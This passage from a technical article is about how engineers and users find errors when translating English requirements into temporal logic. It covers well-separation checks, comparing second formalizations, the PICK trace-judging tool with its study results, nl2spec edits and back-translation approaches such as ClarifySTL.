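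Weak guarantees are not the only way to get a useless controller. The robot that held a door shut satisfied its specification by making an assumption false. A well-separation check looks for this loophole by reversing the controller's goal, asking whether the controller could force the assumptions to fail. It has to ask this after every possible history, as another lift example shows. Suppose the assumptions are:

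- The lift is empty again and again: G F empty.
- Nobody can leave through closed doors: G((¬empty ∧ ¬open) → X ¬empty).

At the start, the lift is empty and people can stay outside, so the controller can't make the assumptions fail. Once somebody has boarded, it can do so by shutting the doors permanently. The lift is then never empty again, and the controller no longer has to answer any calls. A check of only the first state would miss this.

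### Two authors with the same formula

A check that has only the formula cannot always tell whether it matches what the engineer intended, however good the algorithm. Suppose two engineers both submit F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which means that red comes on at least once and eventually stays off. The first engineer wants exactly that, but the second wants red on in exactly one state. The check receives the same input from both, so it must return the same verdict. It therefore either misses the second engineer's mistake or wrongly rejects the first engineer's formula.

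These checks can still be useful because they rely on what people usually mean, and few people want a contradiction or a clause that does nothing. *Little Tricky Logic* suggests that tools also warn about known misconceptions. A warning for F(r ∧ X G ¬r) would help the second engineer and waste a little of the first one's time, so it makes sense if the mistake is common enough.

A model of the system provides some indirect evidence of intent, since its designers knew something about what the system was for. If the formula and the design conflict, at least one is probably wrong. But *Little Tricky Logic* warns that both can be wrong in the same way, in which case no counterexample appears. And if both engineers submit the same model as well as the same formula, the check gives them the same result. The missing evidence has to come from a person's judgement of example behaviours or from another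 statement of the requirement.

### A second formalization

One way to get such evidence is to have a second person translate the same requirement without seeing the first formula. An equivalence test then compares the two formulas, and if they differ, a trace that satisfies only one of them shows how they disagree.

Roy and Huang describe a practical procedure, for LTL on finite traces, that finds a trace on which two formulas disagree. It first tries all traces up to a certain length, starting with the shortest, and returns the first on which the formulas disagree. If it finds none, it uses an automaton search like Spot's. Someone then says whether the trace is acceptable, and that answer rules out one of the two formulas.

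Saha and colleagues' system compares more than two candidate formulas at once. For each formula, it builds one automaton for the traces that only this formula accepts, and another for the traces that it rejects but at least one other candidate accepts. Traces of the first kind suggest that the formula may be too weak, and traces of the second kind suggest that it may be too strong.

A second formula helps only if its author doesn't make the same mistake. In one round of the 2022 survey, 12 of 57 students read "eventually" in the "eager" way. If all 12 did so for the same sentence and wrote equivalent formulas, comparing one of their formulas with that of another student chosen at random from the class would expose the mistake in 45 of 56 cases, or about 80%. In the other 20%, the two formulas would agree and both be wrong.

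More generally, let a be the probability that both authors are right and s the probability that both write the same wrong formula. If their formulas agree, the probability that they are right is

a / (a + s).

Suppose each author is right 72% of the time, like the researchers in the survey. If their errors are independent, both are right about 52% of the time. If they also write the same wrong formula 4% of the time, agreement raises the probability of a correct formula from 72% to about 93%. If they share the same error 15% of the time and are never both wrong in different ways, agreement raises it only to about 80%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 72%.

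Two authors are likely to make the same errors if they learned LTL from the same course, use the same badly defined propositions, or ask the same language model. Using two different methods should help more than using the same method twice. For example, one engineer could write LTL directly while another uses FRET or the pattern catalogue, which supply the outer "always" automatically. The second engineer might still choose the wrong scope, but the first is unlikely to make an equivalent mistake.

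Two authors usually start from the same sentence. Even if both are careful, they would probably translate the lift owner's request as G(call → F arrive), so their agreement would not reveal the missing deadline.

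## Can people find errors by judging example behaviours?

Someone who can't read G(call → F arrive) may still know whether a particular history of the lift is acceptable. A tool can show people example traces and infer from their answers which formula they mean. Prasad and colleagues built such a tool, PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout). Crowdworkers who were not assumed to know any LTL found the right formula with it only 56% of the time, but trained people in two earlier studies had written the right formula only 43% and 44% of the time. Judging examples also worked better than choosing from a list in experiments on two other formal languages.

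### How PICK works

The user describes a requirement in English, and PICK then takes these steps:

1. It collects several candidate formulas, usually about four. They can come from different language models, from repeated attempts by one model, or from rules that imitate known misconceptions.
2. It groups equivalent formulas together, so that the user doesn't have to judge traces for two versions of the same property.
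3. It takes two remaining candidates, A and B, and looks for traces that satisfy one but not the other. This is the same search that an equivalence test uses.
4. It shows the user two traces at a time. The user accepts or rejects each one, or marks it as "unsure".
5. It applies each verdict to all the candidates, not only to A and B.
6. It removes every candidate that has two votes against it, then returns to step 3.

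Accepting a trace counts as a vote for every candidate that the trace satisfies and against every candidate that it violates. Rejecting a trace counts against the candidates that the trace satisfies but doesn't count in favour of the others, because otherwise a candidate could win just because the user disliked the alternatives. Answering "unsure" doesn't affect the votes. The winner needs at least one vote in its favour, and in the experiments it needed four.

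The process can end with one candidate left that has enough support, with all candidates eliminated, or with contradictory user verdicts that leave the choice unresolved. Users can change earlier verdicts at any time. If no candidate is left, they can reword the requirement, and PICK applies their old verdicts to the new candidates.

### A run with two formulas

Suppose the candidates for "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first" are the right formula, (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), and the common wrong answer, F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which is too weak. PICK can then pair a trace that satisfies both formulas with a trace that satisfies only the weak one. The table shows the running totals.

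| Round | Trace | Verdict | Right formula | Weak formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} {r} {} … | accept | 1 for | 1 for |
| 1 | {r} {} {r} {} … | reject | 1 for | 1 for, 1 against |
| 2 | {r} {} … | accept | 2 for | 2 for, 1 against |
| 2 | {r} {r} {} … | reject | 2 for | 2 for, 2 against |

PICK has now eliminated the weak formula without the user having to read either formula. If the user had accepted both traces with two red states, PICK would have eliminated the correct formula instead.

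If each formula accepts a trace that the other rejects, one round can be enough to rule out the wrong one. In their talk, Prasad and colleagues compare the right formula with r ∧ F G ¬r, which requires red in the first state. A user who accepts {} {r} {} … and rejects {r} {r} {} … casts two votes against the wrong formula.

Other candidates are so similar to the right formula that users cannot cast two votes against them. If only red is considered, the dark panel {} … is the only example that separates G(r → X G ¬r) from the right formula. The current version of PICK lowers the vote threshold in such cases, so a single careless click can decide the outcome.

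### The LTL experiment

Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people with programming experience and a knowledge of basic Boolean logic through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. After a tutorial about the panel of lights and three or four practice traces with feedback, participants worked on three requirements from the earlier surveys. They saw only traces, not the candidate formulas, which came from the same surveys and always included the right one.

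The crowdworkers found the right formula in 84 of 150 cases (56%). The trained participants wrote a correct formula in 104 of 240 cases (43%) in the 2022 survey and 59 of 134 cases (44%) in the 2024 survey. If all the answers are treated as independent, the rough 95% confidence intervals for the crowdworkers' lead are 3 to 23 percentage points over the 2022 results and 0 to 24 points over the 2024 results. The team formally claims only that the crowdworkers were at most 10 points worse.

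The results differed greatly between the three requirements. The table shows odds ratios from the data that Prasad and colleagues published with their paper. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, so a ratio above 1 means the crowdworkers did better than the trained participants.

| Requirement | Candidates | Odds ratio, against 2022 | Odds ratio, against 2024 | Median number of traces judged |
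|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 |

Only the differences for "exactly one state" are statistically significant. The crowdworkers did worse than both trained groups on the last requirement, though this could be due to chance. The pattern makes sense because counting red states in a trace is easy, while writing the formula for "exactly one" is hard. The formula for the last requirement, G(r → F b), is a standard textbook example that many trained participants had probably seen before.

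The two groups also did different tasks. The trained participants had to write a formula, while the crowdworkers chose from lists that contained the right one. The crowdworkers clearly did better than random choice, which would be right about 20% of the time, but the experiment can't show how much of their lead over the trained participants comes from judging traces. Researchers could test this by asking trained people to choose from the same lists, with and without PICK.

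### Why so many answers were wrong

Every wrong verdict counts against the right formula, so two mistakes eliminate it unless the user goes back and corrects one. People who chose the right formula for "exactly one state" judged a median of 14 traces. Suppose somebody judges each trace correctly with a probability of 90%, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at most one mistake in 14 traces is then

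0.9¹⁴ + 14 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 58%.

An accuracy of 90% per trace is therefore not enough for reliable results. Real mistakes are probably not independent either. Someone who reads "not necessarily the first" as "not the first" will reject every trace that starts with red and soon eliminate the right formula.

Requiring more votes to eliminate a candidate makes the process more tolerant of mistakes, but also longer. In pilot rounds with regular expressions, a single vote eliminated a candidate, and many participants had none left at the end. After the team raised the threshold to two, the share of these participants fell by an average of 27%. Under the assumptions above, a threshold of three would raise the chance that the right formula survives from 58% to 84% if users still judged 14 traces. But eliminating the wrong formulas would also take more votes, and if users had to judge 21 traces,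 the chance would rise only to 65%.

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) also regard labelled examples as an error-prone way to find out what someone wants from a program. They propose asking multiple-choice questions about the program's behaviour instead.

### Experiments with control groups

Prasad and colleagues also tested PICK on regular expressions, which describe text patterns such as valid dates, and on access-control policies, which state who may do what with a document or a device. These experiments had proper control groups, whose members chose from the same candidates without judging examples. Each condition had 50 participants.

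| Average share of correct answers | Chose from a list | Judged examples and saw the candidates | Judged examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, four problems | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Access-control policies, three problems | 44% | 65% | 67% |

Participants who judged examples did better than the control group on all seven problems, whether or not they saw the candidates. Eight of these 14 differences, two per problem, were statistically significant. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference. Experience didn't prevent errors in the control group, where none of the 13 people who regularly used regular expressions solved both of the problems that the group found hardest.

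One of those problems, about valid dates, had no right candidate, so the correct response was to reject them all. Only 26% of the control group did this, compared with 66–70% of those who judged examples. This is encouraging, because a language model may well produce no correct formula. But part of the gain may come from PICK making people more likely to end up with no answer in general. In the policy experiment, where a right candidate did exist, people who judged examples were also two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate. Having no answer is usually safer than having a wrong one, since the user at least knows that something is unresolved.

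These results are stronger evidence than the LTL comparison that judging examples helps, but they are for languages other than LTL. A string such as a date is easier to understand than an infinite trace, and nobody has run the same controlled experiment on LTL.

### Editing parts of a translation

With other tools, people check the translation itself. In nl2spec, by Cosler and colleagues, a language model matches phrases in the sentence to pieces of the formula. The user can edit, add or delete these pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again. For example, the tool translated "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" as G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps after a. The expert who wrote the sentence meant that b must hold at the same step as a or at the next one. Changing the piece of the formula that matched the second half of the sentence to b ∨ X b produced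 the intended formula.

With Codex, the number of correct translations rose from 16 of 36 sentences to 31 (86%) after at most three rounds of edits. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 12 to 21 (58%). However, the researchers report making these edits themselves, and they had the experts' intended formulas. The result shows that someone who knows the right answer can often steer the model towards it, but it does not show that users would notice the errors.

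The edits also require some knowledge of LTL, since the user has to write pieces such as b ∨ X b. One of the paper's examples shows how easily people can misjudge a formula. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a, and the tool produced a U (b ∨ G a). Both formulas mean a W b, so the edit did not change the meaning, but Cosler and colleagues present the case as an ambiguity that the user resolves by adding brackets.

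Checking the pieces can also miss errors in how they fit together. The tool's prompt gives the model an example translation of "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g", which matches "every" to G, "followed by" to an implication and "eventually" to F. Each match looks right, but the finished formula is G r → F g. Under the usual convention for omitted brackets, this is the weaker formula with the misplaced bracket from the Spot example, not the intended G(r → F g). Wrong scope was also the most common error among the failed translations in *NeuroNL2LTL*.

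### Confirming a sentence or answering questions

Back-translation turns the formula back into English for the user to confirm. The system by Bayat and colleagues does this with fixed rules before it builds a controller. Fixed rules are more trustworthy than a language model, which might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires. However, Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of this check on the final controllers to future work.

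Translating formulas back into English may not catch the most common errors. The translation rules turn r U b into "r holds until b holds", which a user will confirm even if they think b may never hold. A formula with a missing "always", such as r → F b, would become something like "if r holds, then eventually b holds", which has the same ambiguity that may have caused the error. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people judged specifications no better in English than as formulas.

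Pictures might avoid some of this ambiguity. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* discusses ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. The paper's research questions cover the language models' accuracy and consistency, but not whether the drawings help people find errors.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation to decide what to ask the user. The system first asks about missing details, such as how far a signal should decrease. If the requirement is ambiguous, a language model writes several STL formulas for it and translates them back into English. The system then asks the user about the differences between these descriptions. For example, it might ask when "the next 30 seconds" begin.

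Ten people with at least three years of experience in STL tested the system. After they answered its questions, 92–98% of the resulting formulas were correct, depending on the data set and the type of problem. When general-purpose language models asked the questions without the system's special training, 58–82% were correct. The questions can also reveal problems that people overlook. Three computer science students who had learned the basics of STL were right only about 72% of the time when they judged whether a requirement was ambiguous.

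These figures say little about ordinary users. The participants were specialists, and they answered questions about requirements from existing data sets, not about systems they wanted to build themselves. A clear sentence can also still get a wrong formula, as the paper's main example shows. After the questions, the requirement is that if x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, x₂ must decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The system's formula is

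F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

Here the 30 seconds start at time zero. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula constrains x₂ only during the first 30 seconds, not after x₁ exceeds 0.2. It also requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 instead of to decrease by 0.5. A single example signal could have exposed both errors.

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes an earlier system that combines questions with demonstrations of a robot's task. In its experiments, a program that knew the true formula answered the questions, so the success rates don't reflect mistakes people might make in answering.

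### What example traces can miss

PICK looks for traces that its candidates classify differently, so it can easily miss an error that they all share, such as the missing deadline in the lift requirement. PICK may show further traces to confirm the last candidate, but an arrival two or three states after the call will probably look prompt to the owner, who would have to see a very long wait to notice the problem.

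More varied candidate formulas would help, and PICK can produce them with misconception rules like those of the LTL Tutor. These rules are useful if the language model's formula is right and the user needs to see how it differs from likely mistakes. But if the model has left out the "always", the user needs a candidate that restores it, so the tool should also apply the rules in reverse.

Traces also become harder to judge when a state contains many propositions. Prasad and colleagues argue that complicated formulas don't necessarily need long traces, because even large candidate formulas may differ on traces of two or three states. But their participants saw only three lights. A state of a real controller could involve dozens of signals, and no experiment shows how well people would judge those traces. The team left out database queries partly because their results are also hard to judge.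 Users often have to compare a query's result with the underlying tables, and participants in a study of an earlier tool found this difficult even with small databases.

A tool could make traces easier to read by hiding every proposition that the candidates don't mention, but this could also hide the error. If none of the candidates mentions fire, the owner would see a lift answering a call and accept the trace without knowing that the building was on fire.
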